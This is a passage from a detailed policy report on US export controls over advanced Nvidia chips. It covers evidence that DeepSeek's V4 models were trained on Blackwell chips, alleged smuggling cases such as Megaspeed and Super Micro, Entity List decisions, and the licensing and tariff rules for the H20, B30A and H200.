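DePue identified only the kind of chip that created the starting values. In principle, DeepSeek could have created them on a single Blackwell machine and trained V4 on other hardware. Owen notes that TechCrunch nevertheless described the models as trained on the restricted chips, whereas DePue says only that his findings support that inference. *Заборонені чіпи Nvidia стоять за найпотужнішими моделями штучного інтелекту в Китаї* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of TechCrunch's story, does acknowledge that DeepSeek may not have used Nvidia chips for all the training.

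The inference is still a good one. Training software normally creates the starting values when a run begins, on the machines that will do the training, and a developer has little reason to create them elsewhere. DeepSeek may have moved V4 to other chips partway through, but it would be surprising if Blackwells had done none of the main training.

DePue estimates that V4-Pro needed 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells and V4-Flash 1,000 to 1,500, if each model was trained on the kind of chip that initialised it. He divides the computation each model required by what one chip can do at 35 per cent of its maximum speed, in two to three months for V4-Pro and six to eight weeks for V4-Flash. The same method gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips for V3, a range that includes the 2,048 DeepSeek had disclosed.

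These estimates are much less certain than the matches. DePue's full ranges are 750 to 6,000 chips for V4-Pro and 250 to 4,500 for V4-Flash. A lot depends on which speed counts as the maximum. With the B200's 8-bit speed and a run of ten weeks, or about 6 million seconds, V4-Pro would have needed:

9.7 × 10²⁴ ÷ (0.35 × 4,500 × 10¹² × 6 × 10⁶) ≈ 1,000 chips

At the 16-bit speed, which is half as high, the result is about 2,000. Antipov reports an estimate of 3,000 for V4-Pro and 12,000 for five Chinese training runs combined, but the best estimates in DePue's table add up to between 6,600 and 9,250. Unemployment Labs may have revised its figures after Antipov wrote.

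At the study's price of roughly $70,000 each, 2,000 to 2,500 chips would cost $140 million to $175 million. Whoever bought them will have invoices, bank transfers and electricity bills, evidence that can't be found in the model's weights. DePue says his findings do not establish where the chips were, how DeepSeek got access to them, or whether anyone violated export controls.

### Four accounts and the rules

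Several accounts of DeepSeek's chips are equally consistent with the model weights. They differ on where the chips were and who owned them, and those facts determine whether anyone broke the rules in force before V4's release.

| Account | Requirement broken | By whom | Fact that decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smugglers sent the chips directly to Inner Mongolia | The licence requirement for China | Whoever shipped them, and DeepSeek if it knowingly took part or used them | Whether the chips are in China |
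| A foreign front company bought them for a data centre abroad and moved them later | The licence requirement for China; also the headquarters rule, if the front had a Chinese parent | The front; also the seller, if the front had a Chinese parent | Whether the chips left the data centre, and who owned the front |
| A Chinese-owned company bought them and used them abroad | The headquarters rule | The seller, and the buyer if it knew | Where the buyer's ultimate parent was based |
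| DeepSeek rented them abroad | Normally none | Normally nobody | Whether the chips stayed abroad, and whether their owner had acquired them lawfully |

**Direct smuggling.** If the official was right that the chips were in Inner Mongolia, a violation almost certainly occurred, and investigators would mainly need to prove the location. A serial number from the site, matched to Nvidia's sales records, would be enough to show that a particular chip was there. It would also identify the first buyer, and investigators could trace the chip from there to the smuggler.

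Proof that DeepSeek used a Blackwell chip would not show that it owned the chip. The Information reported that another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, had trained its Kimi K3 model on Blackwells in the data centres of two other Chinese firms, according to Tom's Hardware. DeepSeek could have had a similar arrangement, in which case it could argue in its defence that it had only bought a service.

The Information's sources described **a front company**, which could also explain how the chips got to Inner Mongolia. If the front was secretly Chinese-owned, the seller could still be fined despite a passed inspection.

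The inspection would help an honest seller show that it had believed the front's story. It would help less with a second order. If the front came back for another few hundred servers and couldn't show the seller that the first batch was still running, the seller would have good reason to suspect where those first servers had gone.

*Nvidia, Jensen Huang & China Chip Smuggling Explained with Jing Yang* (Leong, 2026) discusses allegations that Megaspeed and other companies supplied Nvidia chips to China, including a $7.5 billion gap that suggests there were further intermediaries. If the allegations are true, smuggling through intermediaries was extensive enough to make The Information's story more plausible, but they don't show that any of those chips went to DeepSeek.

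The kind of chip counts against this account, at least for V4-Pro. Tom's Hardware reported that smugglers and their customers preferred eight-chip servers, such as those that hold the B200. V4-Flash's match fits that preference, but V4-Pro's doesn't. Nvidia mainly sells the GB200 and GB300 in liquid-cooled racks of 72 chips that weigh more than a tonne, which would be much harder for a smuggler to dismantle and rebuild. Smugglers could still have done so, and they may not always have kept to the servers they preferred. But the two models apparently started on different kinds of system, so DeepSeek may have trained V4-Flash on smuggled chips in China and V4-Pro on rented ones abroad. In that case, there would be a violation behind V4-Flash but perhaps not behind V4-Pro.

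The reports about Moonshot show why it is risky to rely too much on any single account. The Information's sources described eight-chip servers in China, whereas DePue matched Kimi K3 to the GB200 or GB300. Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, said that Moonshot had gained access to high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand. These claims might all be true of different parts of Moonshot's work, but if they are all about the main training run, at least one is wrong.

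**A Chinese-owned buyer abroad.** Neither The Information nor the official said that DeepSeek used chips bought by a Chinese-owned company abroad. If it did, the official was wrong about Inner Mongolia, but the seller still broke the published rules unless it had a licence. The buyer could have the same ultimate parent as DeepSeek or belong to another Chinese group that shared its chips.

Any purchase for V4 happened before BIS's guidance of May 2026, and most likely during the year when it was unclear what BIS had suspended. The seller could plausibly claim an honest mistake, but anyone who shipped the chips to China could not. BIS would therefore find the sale harder to punish than the violations in the other two accounts.

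**Rented chips.** Stephen Wu, an investment fund manager quoted by China Money Network, says that "US export controls restrict where a chip is shipped, not who uses it". His statement overlooks the headquarters rule but is about right for an ordinary rental in early 2026. If V4-Pro used 2,000 chips or more, as DePue estimates, it would have used at least six times the computing-power threshold that BIS introduced in November 2026. Suppliers to a data centre offering the same service now would therefore generally need a licence.

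To test this account, investigators would need the cluster's ownership records and a visit to the building.

DeepSeek could answer much of the allegation by naming a data centre that it had lawfully rented. But the data centre could then lose its supply of Nvidia chips because of the publicity, so DeepSeek's silence is only weak evidence against a rental. The main evidence against a rental is that the unnamed official and The Information's sources said the chips were in China.

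## What the US government has done about it

If the chips are in China, the US government is in the best position to prove it, by bringing a case. By early December 2026 it had not announced any charge, penalty or Entity List entry against DeepSeek over Blackwell chips. This is only weak evidence in DeepSeek's favour, because prosecutors can keep an indictment sealed and smuggling investigations often take years. The administration had also prepared one measure against DeepSeek before the official spoke to Reuters, but held it back for reasons that seem to have little to do with the evidence.

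### The listing that BIS did not publish

An interagency committee approved DeepSeek for the Entity List in 2025, according to two unnamed people cited in Reuters' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* (16 June 2026). The Commerce Department chairs the committee, which also includes the Defense, Energy and State departments and sometimes the Treasury. The committee generally decides who goes on the list, according to the Federal Register, but suppliers have no duty to follow an addition until BIS publishes it as a rule. As of the Reuters story, BIS had not done so for DeepSeek, the Chinese memory-chip maker CXMT or more than 100 other companies.

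Reuters did not report the committee's reasons, but it noted that a senior State Department official had told it in 2025 that DeepSeek had supported China's military and intelligence operations and had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get advanced American chips illegally. Either would be a normal reason for a listing. The second resembles The Information's later account of how the Blackwells travelled, though the official described only an attempt and did not name a chip. The committee acted in 2025, so its approval was not a response to the February 2026 statement. Nobody outside the government can tell whether it rested on some of the same intelligence.

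The sources told Reuters that BIS had waited because its head, Jeffrey Kessler, had tried since late 2025 to avoid listing Chinese parties, for fear of raising tensions with Beijing. China controls most of the supply of rare earth minerals, which American carmakers, chipmakers and defence firms need, and had shown it was willing to restrict them. BIS did not directly answer when Reuters asked why it had stopped updating the list, and did not comment on DeepSeek.

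Some public decisions fit this account. In September 2025, BIS extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed parties. Weeks later, the administration agreed to suspend the extension as part of a trade truce with China, from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). The Pentagon has a separate list of companies that it believes help China's military. It briefly posted a new version in February 2026, while President Trump's trip to Beijing was pending, according to The Jerusalem Post. Less than a month after the trip, it published a version that included Alibaba, Baidu and BYD. So the administration was willing to name very large Chinese companies, at least after the trip and on a list that mainly affects Pentagon contracts.

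China's foreign ministry responded to the Reuters story by repeating its objection to the Entity List as a whole. *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, quoted the view that a hold on new listings, if real, was "a positive signal" for US-China relations.

### What a listing would change for DeepSeek

For Blackwell chips, almost nothing. A supplier already needs a licence to send DeepSeek a B200, and BIS already presumes that it will refuse.

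A listing would affect nearly everything else. BIS sets the terms for each entry separately, but it often requires a licence for every item subject to the EAR and presumes denial. On those terms, DeepSeek would lose its chance of a case-by-case decision on the H200, most licence exceptions, and lawful access to ordinary processors, network switches, spare parts and much American software.

Listing DeepSeek would not take away any chips it already has, and a second licence requirement is unlikely to deter smugglers who already ignore the first. DeepSeek could still rent computing time abroad, within the limits BIS set in November 2026. Americans could still download its models, because the list restricts only what people supply to a company.

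A listing would have covered only the companies BIS named while the ownership rule was suspended, but with the rule in force it would also cover any subsidiary at least half owned by DeepSeek.

One purpose of the list is to warn suppliers about customers they know nothing about. One of the sources made this point to Reuters about other companies waiting to be listed, including several that had supplied parts for Russian drones recovered in Poland. Another source said the government had identified dozens of Chinese companies that were selling restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese universities, but had not listed them. Leaving these companies off the list probably matters more for enforcing the Blackwell controls than leaving off DeepSeek, which is already well known. A distributor in Singapore, for example, may not know that its customer resells chips in China.

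### The smuggling prosecutions

The government has done much more against suppliers. Seventeen defendants in six investigations had faced charges under the Trump administration over the alleged smuggling of "billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors", according to the US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (17 November 2026). The statement gives no figure for convictions.

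In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company Hao Global had pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export activities in a case prosecutors called Operation Gatekeeper. They had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of Nvidia H100s and H200s, which are Hopper chips rather than Blackwells. In a letter from the US Senate (2026), dated 20 March, the Republicans Tom Cotton and Bill Huizenga write that the ring bought chips through straw purchasers, who hid the real customer, and removed the manufacturer's labels before trying to ship the chips to China.

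The same letter describes a second American case, in which prosecutors accused four men of sending Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Those chips were also Hoppers, or the even older A100. In Singapore, police raided more than 20 locations early in 2025 and charged three people with fraud, accusing them of falsifying papers to hide that chips officially bound for Malaysia were going to China. Such charges are one way around the limited reach of American export law, since a local prosecutor can charge a middleman with lying to a supplier without having to enforce that law.

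The largest case concerns servers from Super Micro Computer, an American company that builds servers with Nvidia chips. In March 2026 the Justice Department unsealed an indictment of three people, including a co-founder of the company. According to the US Senate letter, the smuggled chips were worth billions of dollars, and the defendants sold the servers through a shell company and built "dummy" servers to show auditors. They allegedly used hair dryers to loosen the labels and stickers on the real servers, then stuck them on the dummies.

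If prosecutors can prove this, it will weaken Nvidia's reply that the smuggling The Information described "seems far-fetched". The Super Micro defendants allegedly went to just as much trouble to fool auditors, on a far larger scale than V4 would have needed. But this doesn't connect DeepSeek to these servers, and Cotton and Huizenga list the DeepSeek allegation separately.

In *FY27 BIS Budget*, his 14 July testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Kessler (2026) cited the indictment as one of his agency's successes and did not mention a conviction. Neither the testimony nor the letter identifies the generation of the chips in the Super Micro servers.

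### Megaspeed

The best public evidence that a company under suspicion had Blackwell chips concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore-based computing provider. Nobody had reported any charges against it by late November 2026.

Cotton and Huizenga say that Megaspeed is a spin-off of a cloud company owned by the Chinese government and that it imported over $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware. A Chinese ultimate parent would bring Megaspeed's purchases under the headquarters rule even if no chip ever left Malaysia.

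According to the US Department of Justice, the Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. That month, BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

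The "no sell" list did not stop the supply. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg's reporting that, according to Malaysian trade records, Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300s, worth about $787 million, in November 2025. By Will DePue's estimate of 2,000 to 2,500 chips for V4-Pro, that month's imports would fill at least seven such clusters. The imports were not necessarily illegal. The "no sell" list was Nvidia's own decision, not a government order, and whether the sellers needed a licence under a requirement that BIS was again enforcing depends on who owned Megaspeed.

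Nvidia's own checks do not establish where the hardware went. The company said in November 2025 that it had found everything where it should be, and a month later that it had checked further warehouses holding the missing hardware. But Stanciuc also relays Bloomberg's findings that Nvidia gave US officials a count of chips sold through its partners that was 50,000 too low, and that two of the eight data-centre operators it claimed to have visited said they had no Megaspeed equipment. Nvidia sells mostly through other companies and may not have known what they had sold, so the wrong count does not prove diversion or concealment. It does weaken Nvidia's assurances about smuggling, including the one about DeepSeek.

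The Commerce Department paused its own inquiry into Megaspeed in 2025, and accounts differ on why. According to the Taiwanese news report *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (黃, 2026), the New York Times reported that the pause happened because Nvidia's general counsel had contacted the investigators and told them that a senior Commerce official had agreed to it. Commerce officials replied that the senior official had not interfered or told investigators to share information with Nvidia. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) attributes the pause to a request from the Justice Department.

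These accounts can be reconciled. Prosecutors often ask a regulator to stand aside so that its questions don't disturb a criminal case, and they would have had more reason to ask if a lawyer for the main supplier had been talking to the investigators. The two departments said in their joint statement that they wanted to correct inaccurate reporting. *美商務部、司法部罕見聯合公布「Megaspeed」調查進度 駁不準確報導* (吳, 2026), another Taiwanese report, presents their timeline as a denial that the investigation was interrupted. But the departments didn't mention the lawyer's contact or a pause. They said only that the Justice Department took over the lead, which is compatible with both.

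BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List on 23 November 2026, 17 months after the inspection. It also listed Megaspeed's parent company Swiftdata, four related companies in Malaysia and Thailand, and Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. Suppliers now need a licence to send anything subject to the EAR to any of the seven companies, and BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial. BIS cited a "significant risk" of the companies "being or becoming involved" in diverting advanced chips, according to *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), a post on the news blog Bot Mutiny that quotes the rule. BIS did not say that any diversion had taken place, and a listing does not require such a finding.

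Megaspeed had denied wrongdoing a week earlier and said it had hired outside lawyers to investigate. Alibaba called the listing of Apex "erroneous" and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips (Liang, 2026, *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks*). Corporate records show a financial link between Apex and Speedmatrix, one of the Malaysian companies, which pledged computer and network equipment to Apex in June 2024 as security for its obligations under a contract.

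A pledge leaves the equipment where it is, so it isn't an export. If Speedmatrix defaulted and Apex took over servers containing advanced chips, the transfer would need a licence because Apex's ultimate parent is Chinese. Alibaba's incorporation in the Cayman Islands would not exempt the transfer, because the rule depends on where a parent has its headquarters.

The listing will hurt Megaspeed far more than one would hurt DeepSeek, because a company that rents out Nvidia chips needs new ones every year and spare parts in between. Until the listing, the Commerce Department had allowed Nvidia to keep sending Megaspeed parts. But the listing came a year after $787 million of GB300s had arrived in a single month.

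### Record fines and a frozen list

Kessler's defence of his record rests mainly on money. In his July testimony, Kessler said that BIS had imposed $324 million in penalties in 2025, up from $16 million in 2024, and that administrative penalties in 2026 were already double the previous year's. The settlements he named from the past year were these:

| Company | Penalty | What the case concerned |
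|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials | $252 million | Chipmaking equipment shipped illegally through another country |
| Cadence Design Systems | $95 million | Illegal export of chip design software |
| Bosch | $36 million | Microelectronics and automotive software diverted to a company on the Entity List |

These penalties are large by the agency's past standards, but none was for AI processors, and all three companies are established Western businesses with a lot to lose. The companies that smuggle Blackwells tend to be new, foreign and easy to abandon, and a fine has little effect on a shell company with no money.

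Kessler also told the committee that his enforcement staff had more cases and leads than they could handle. The unit had 299 positions and a budget of $122 million in the 2026 financial year. In the 2027 budget, the President asked Congress for 669 positions and $301 million, and for an increase in enforcement officers abroad from 25 to 65. The extra officers would be useful in cases like the DeepSeek allegation, where somebody has to visit a building in Malaysia more than once to check that the servers are still there.

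*Additions to the Entity List* (2025) records that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added 29 entries on 8 October 2025, 19 of them in China. BIS then added none for at least eight months, a gap that understaffing doesn't explain. Philip Luck, a supply chain researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that this was the longest gap in more than a decade. Kevin Kurland, a former Commerce Department official, said it showed trade policy "overshadowing" a critical national security tool. BIS replied that it used many tools, including the Entity List, "on a daily basis".

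The critics have the stronger argument. The committee had already investigated DeepSeek and the others, and publishing a list takes hardly any investigators. An administration may reasonably decide that a steady supply of rare earths matters more than a hundred listings, but that is a trade decision, and record fines for other companies don't answer criticism of it. The Megaspeed listing answers that criticism only in part. BIS acted against a subsidiary of one of China's largest companies, but all seven entries are in Southeast Asia, and DeepSeek was not among them.

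### Checking where a chip is

Cotton and Huizenga's proposed Chip Security Act would supplement site visits with a technical check, requiring exporters of controlled advanced chips to include a way to verify the chips' location. As introduced in May 2025, the bill would also require exporters to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been diverted or tampered with.

One method that engineers have suggested uses the time a signal takes to travel. A trusted computer at a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip answers with a secret key that only it holds, and the computer measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If the answer comes back within 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be further away than:

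200 km × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

A computer in Kuala Lumpur would have to wait at least about 43 milliseconds for a response from a chip in Inner Mongolia, about 4,300 kilometres away. A smuggler could make the chip seem further away by delaying its response, but couldn't make it seem nearer. Dummy servers with genuine labels would fail this test because a label can't respond to the challenge.

A smuggler could disconnect the chips, since a cluster can train a model without an internet connection. The exporter would then know that several hundred chips had stopped responding, but not where they were. That knowledge would still strengthen the case against a seller who then filled another order from the same customer. The check would not help with the headquarters rule or with rentals, where the chips' location is not in dispute. It would also do little about chips already in China, unless Nvidia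 could add the check through a software update.

Congress had not passed the bill by 20 March 2026, when its sponsors wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. They asked him to start requiring technical safeguards against diversion without waiting for the bill to pass, but conceded that "no tool is foolproof".

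## How the H20, B30A and H200 were treated

While refusing to allow Blackwell sales to China, the administration restricted Nvidia's H20 and then allowed its sale there. It considered allowing the B30A, a reduced Blackwell, but decided against it. It then agreed to sales of the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's computing power. It also wanted a share of the money from H20 and H200 sales.

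### The H20

The H20 scores just below the thresholds in ECCN 3A090, so at the start of 2025 Nvidia could sell it in China without a licence. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth in the quarter that ended in April. On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to export to China the H20 or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or the speed of its connections to other chips. Nvidia told investors that the government had cited the risk of the chips ending up in a Chinese supercomputer.

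BIS imposed the license requirement on the H20 by letter, without changing the control list. Such a letter takes effect at once and binds only the company that receives it. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for its stock and supply contracts for the H20, which it had designed for China.

On 14 July Nvidia announced that the government had assured it of licences. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, linked the reversal to a trade deal over rare earth magnets. The licence requirement stayed in place, and BIS began approving applications in August.

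On 11 August President Trump confirmed that, in return for the export licences, Nvidia would give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales in China. He said he had first asked for 20 per cent. AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, agreed to the same share for its own reduced-performance chip, the MI308. Later that month Nvidia told investors that officials expected 15 per cent or more, but that the government had published no regulation requiring it.

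By then Beijing had turned against the H20. On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" security risks in the chip, and Nvidia denied there were any. In August officials urged Chinese companies to avoid it, particularly for government work. Nvidia sold about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025, roughly one per cent of its H20 sales in the quarter before the restriction took hold. The US government's 15 per cent share would be about $7.5 million.

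### The B30A

At the same August press conference, Trump said he might allow a Blackwell with its performance cut by 30 to 50 per cent. About a week later, Reuters reported that Nvidia was developing the B30A, which would have roughly half the computing power of a B300.

Trump said in late October that he expected to discuss Blackwell with President Xi Jinping when they met in South Korea, but said afterwards that they had not discussed it. In an interview broadcast on 2 November, he said the United States would not let China have the most advanced chips. The Information reported a few days later that the White House had told other agencies it would not allow sales of the B30A.

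BIS published no record of this refusal and didn't need to, because a chip with the B30A's reported performance falls under 3A090.a, and BIS already presumed denial for all such chips. The refusal didn't change the policy, so it would last only as long as the president held his view.

### The H200 announcement

On 8 December 2025, Trump announced on social media that Nvidia could ship the H200 to approved customers in China. He excluded Blackwell and its successor, Rubin. ArcaMax, a news site, quoted him as writing that "$25% will be paid to the United States of America". He did not specify who would pay it or under what law.

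The post did not change the regulations. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed them five weeks later, with a rule that took effect on 15 January 2026. In its press release, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), BIS presented the rule as following from Trump's announcement.

### What the January rule required

The rule's limits for case-by-case review are a TPP of 21,000 and a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes a second, well above the H200's figures of about 16,000 and 4,800. They seem to fit AMD's MI325X, the other chip BIS names as an example. Its advertised 8-bit speed of about 2,615 trillion operations a second gives it a TPP of about 20,900, and its bandwidth is 6,000 gigabytes a second.

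The licensing route covered only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but shipments directly from Taiwan to Shanghai still faced a presumption of denial, as did transfers between companies in China. Alibaba could therefore receive licensed H200s in Hangzhou but was unlikely to get permission to pass them on to DeepSeek.

Sales to Chinese-owned companies elsewhere also stayed under the presumption of denial. BIS had a reasonable motive, since it can ask more questions about a sale that goes through the United States, but the odd result was that Alibaba had a better chance of getting an H200 for a data centre in China than for one in Singapore.

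This part of the rule also bears on the dispute over whether Chinese subsidiaries abroad could buy advanced chips without a licence before May 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security would have had no reason to set a review policy for those sales in January if it thought they needed no licence. The law firm Covington (2026) told clients that month that the administration was still enforcing the requirement for Chinese-headquartered buyers outside China. Neither the rule nor Covington's advice fixed the drafting problem that the AI Diffusion Rule had created, but an exporter who read either had less excuse for thinking that the requirement no longer applied.

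An applicant also has to meet a long list of conditions:

- **Volume.** Exports of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to American customers for use in the United States.
- **American supply.** The exports must not delay any American customer's order for the company's advanced chips, or use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for users in the United States.
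- **Military and other barred users.** The chips must not be for military, military-intelligence, nuclear, missile, or chemical or biological weapons purposes. No company on the Entity List may take part in the sale or use the chips remotely.
- **Customer screening.** The Chinese recipient must have procedures to keep barred users from getting remote access, and the applicant must describe them to BIS.
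- **Remote users.** The applicant must list the intended cloud customers in China and seven other places, and those whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in one of them.
- **Site security.** The applicant must describe how the recipient will protect the chips physically.
- **Testing.** An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States must check every shipment there before export.

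BIS measures the volume cap in total TPP in the binding text, but refers to the amount of product shipped in the introduction. Both measures give the same limit because the cap compares exports of a chip with American sales of the same chip. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers since the chip's launch, it could export 500,000 to China. The cap therefore allows more exports of a chip the longer it has been on sale.

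The supply condition is also easier to meet with an older chip, though mainly if the chips already exist. TSMC makes Hopper and Blackwell on closely related production lines. If Nvidia ordered new H200s for China, it would have to show that it was not using capacity that could have made Blackwells for Americans. BIS would find this hard to check because it depends on what TSMC would have done otherwise.

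The conditions for cloud providers could also restrict models trained on the chips. Unless BIS authorises it, a recipient that rents out computing power may not transfer the weights of such a model to any end user not disclosed in the licence. Read literally, this would stop Alibaba, which runs a large cloud business, from publishing the weights of a model trained on licensed H200s. The recipient must also keep military users from accessing "any algorithm" trained on the chips, even indirectly. A company could do that for named business customers, but it's hard to see how it could for a public chatbot with millions of users.

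The laboratory may test a sample from each batch rather than every chip. It checks the chip's performance against the application, which guards against a manufacturer shipping a faster chip than it described. Testing does not show where the chip goes afterwards. For that, BIS relied on the recipient's own procedures and on inspections, which Kessler later said buyers had to accept as a condition of purchase.

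An application without the required certification, or a commitment to supply it before export, goes back to the presumption of denial.

### The B200 and B30A under the same rule

The B200 fails both numerical tests, while the B30A fails only the TPP test. Nvidia would have to cut the B30A's computing power by another 22 to 30 per cent to get its TPP below 21,000.

A chip with exactly half the B200's computing power and bandwidth would pass. Its TPP would be 18,000 and its bandwidth 4,000, both close to the H200's. The numerical limits therefore do not exclude all Blackwell chips. Trump's suggested cut of 30 to 50 per cent may or may not be enough, because a B200 has to lose about 42 per cent of its computing power to qualify.

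The other conditions would have blocked such a chip anyway. BIS says in its summary of the rule that the chip must have been commercially available in the United States when the rule was published, and Nvidia was not selling a reduced Blackwell there. The volume cap would also have blocked it, because exports to China could not exceed half of American sales, and there were none. Even with a higher TPP limit, Nvidia would first have to sell two B30As to Americans for every one it sent to China under this rule. Few Americans would want a chip with half the performance of the one they could already buy, unless it was cheap.

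### The 25 per cent payment

On 14 January, the day before the rule took effect, Trump signed a proclamation imposing a 25 per cent tariff on imports of certain advanced chips. He acted under section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president adjust imports that threaten national security. According to Covington, the tariff's performance criteria are similar but not identical to those in BIS's rule, and imports that help build up the American technology supply chain are exempt.

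A Taiwanese-made H200 can get case-by-case review only if it is tested in the United States and exported from there. The importer therefore owes the tariff when the chip enters the country. Under the H20 arrangement, the government had asked for a share of Nvidia's revenue, whereas the tariff is a tax on the import's declared value. If that value is lower than the price the Chinese customer pays, the government gets less than 25 per cent of the sale.

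The detour makes sense as a way around the Constitution's Export Clause, which says that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The clause has no exception for national security, and it was the basis of the main objection to the 15 per cent arrangement. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a harbour charge on exports, even though the government called it a user fee, because the amount depended on the value of the cargo and not on the use of the harbour. A percentage of chip revenue has the same defect, since it also depends on the value of the goods.

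Defenders of the H20 arrangement argued that Nvidia agreed to pay, so the money was not a tax. This argument is weak, because Nvidia could not lawfully sell the chips without a licence, and courts are wary when a government bargains for something it may not lawfully demand. Their better argument was that an H20 sent from Taiwan to China is not exported from "any State", so the clause may not apply. That argument does not work for the H200, which has to be shipped from the United States.

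There was also a statutory objection, because the Export Control Reform Act forbids any fee "in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a licence application. Taking 15 per cent of later sales conflicts with the evident purpose of that rule, although a defender could argue that the wording allows it because the payment is the price of a licence and not a fee for considering the application. If Congress did not want BIS to charge for reviewing an application, it presumably did not want BIS to charge far more for approving one.

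The tariff avoids most of these legal problems. The Constitution allows duties on imports, the importer owes the money before any export takes place, and BIS does not collect it. The Supreme Court has also read section 232 broadly. In *Federal Energy Administration v. Algonquin SNG* (1976), it allowed a president to use the section to charge licence fees on imported oil.

Critics can still object that the tariff is in substance an export duty, because the government requires the import only so that it can tax the export. Customs law gives this objection some support. The government normally refunds most of an import duty when the importer re-exports the goods, so the tariff raises money from these chips only if the government withholds the refund. Critics can also object that section 232 concerns imports that threaten national security, and a chip that stops in the United States for a test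 on its way to China is a strange example of such an import. The government can answer that the testing has a purpose of its own and that the tariff also covers some chips that stay in the country.

The tariff has a much stronger legal basis than the 15 per cent arrangement, though it could be challenged because it matches the export rule so closely. In practice, it is hard to find anyone to bring the case. Nvidia paid for access to a market it wanted, and would risk its licences by suing. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts BIS's decisions from the usual form of judicial review, so anyone who sued would probably have to rely on the Constitution or contest the tariff itself.

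### Permission and delivery

Nvidia could deliver an H200 to a Chinese company only if the US government granted a licence on terms that Nvidia and the customer would accept, and the Chinese government allowed the import. As of February 2026, neither condition had been met.

The US government had said in January that it was willing to license sales to ByteDance. Nvidia had not accepted the customer-screening condition as drafted, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Chip Sale to ByteDance Subject to US Govt Conditions* (2026), which relays a Reuters report of 4 February. Chinese officials had reportedly told companies in mid-January that they would approve H200 imports only in special cases, such as university research. By the end of the month they had given ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent permission to import more than 400,000 chips in total, but were still settling the conditions.

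By May the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese firms, but Nvidia had delivered nothing. *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, reports that Kessler told Congress on 14 July that shipments had begun but were "very few". The Foundation for Defense of Democracies brief *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026) adds that Kessler said BIS had refused some orders.

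Kessler gave Congress a confidential list of the applications. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, made licensing records public on 19 November. According to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), companies had asked to sell 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000. Mast had sponsored a bill on export licences for AI chips, which the White House adviser David Sacks opposed, saying it would limit the president's power.

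That is about a quarter of what the companies wanted, though BIS may not have refused the rest, since some applications could still have been pending. The approvals date from December 2025 to May 2026. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists the largest:

| Chinese group | Nvidia chips | AMD chips |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 75,000 | none listed |
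| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| DiDi | none listed | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | none listed | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | none listed |
| BYD | 4,000 | none listed |

The tables the committee released are dated 11 May 2026 and list the approved transactions as "Approved, not shipped". They are good evidence of what BIS allowed, but they do not cover later deliveries.

The committee stressed that some of these buyers are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) also reports that Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD are on the list. Their listing does not show that BIS ignored its own condition on military users, because the EAR define a military end user by what it does, and the Pentagon's list is a separate judgement under a different law. The Pentagon added Alibaba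 only in June, after the approvals. Tencent's case is harder for BIS to explain, because the company had been on the list since January 2025.

The committee also said that Nvidia had asked to use "possible chip-smuggling fronts" as intermediaries for some sales. If so, BIS's screening of the parties mattered more than anything the laboratory tested. But the committee was describing requests, and the word "possible" leaves open whether the companies were fronts.

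The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who say that Kessler pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. In public, he had emphasised how few chips had shipped. He could have pushed for faster approvals even though few chips shipped, because by the summer the main obstacle was in Beijing.

### The chips in Hong Kong

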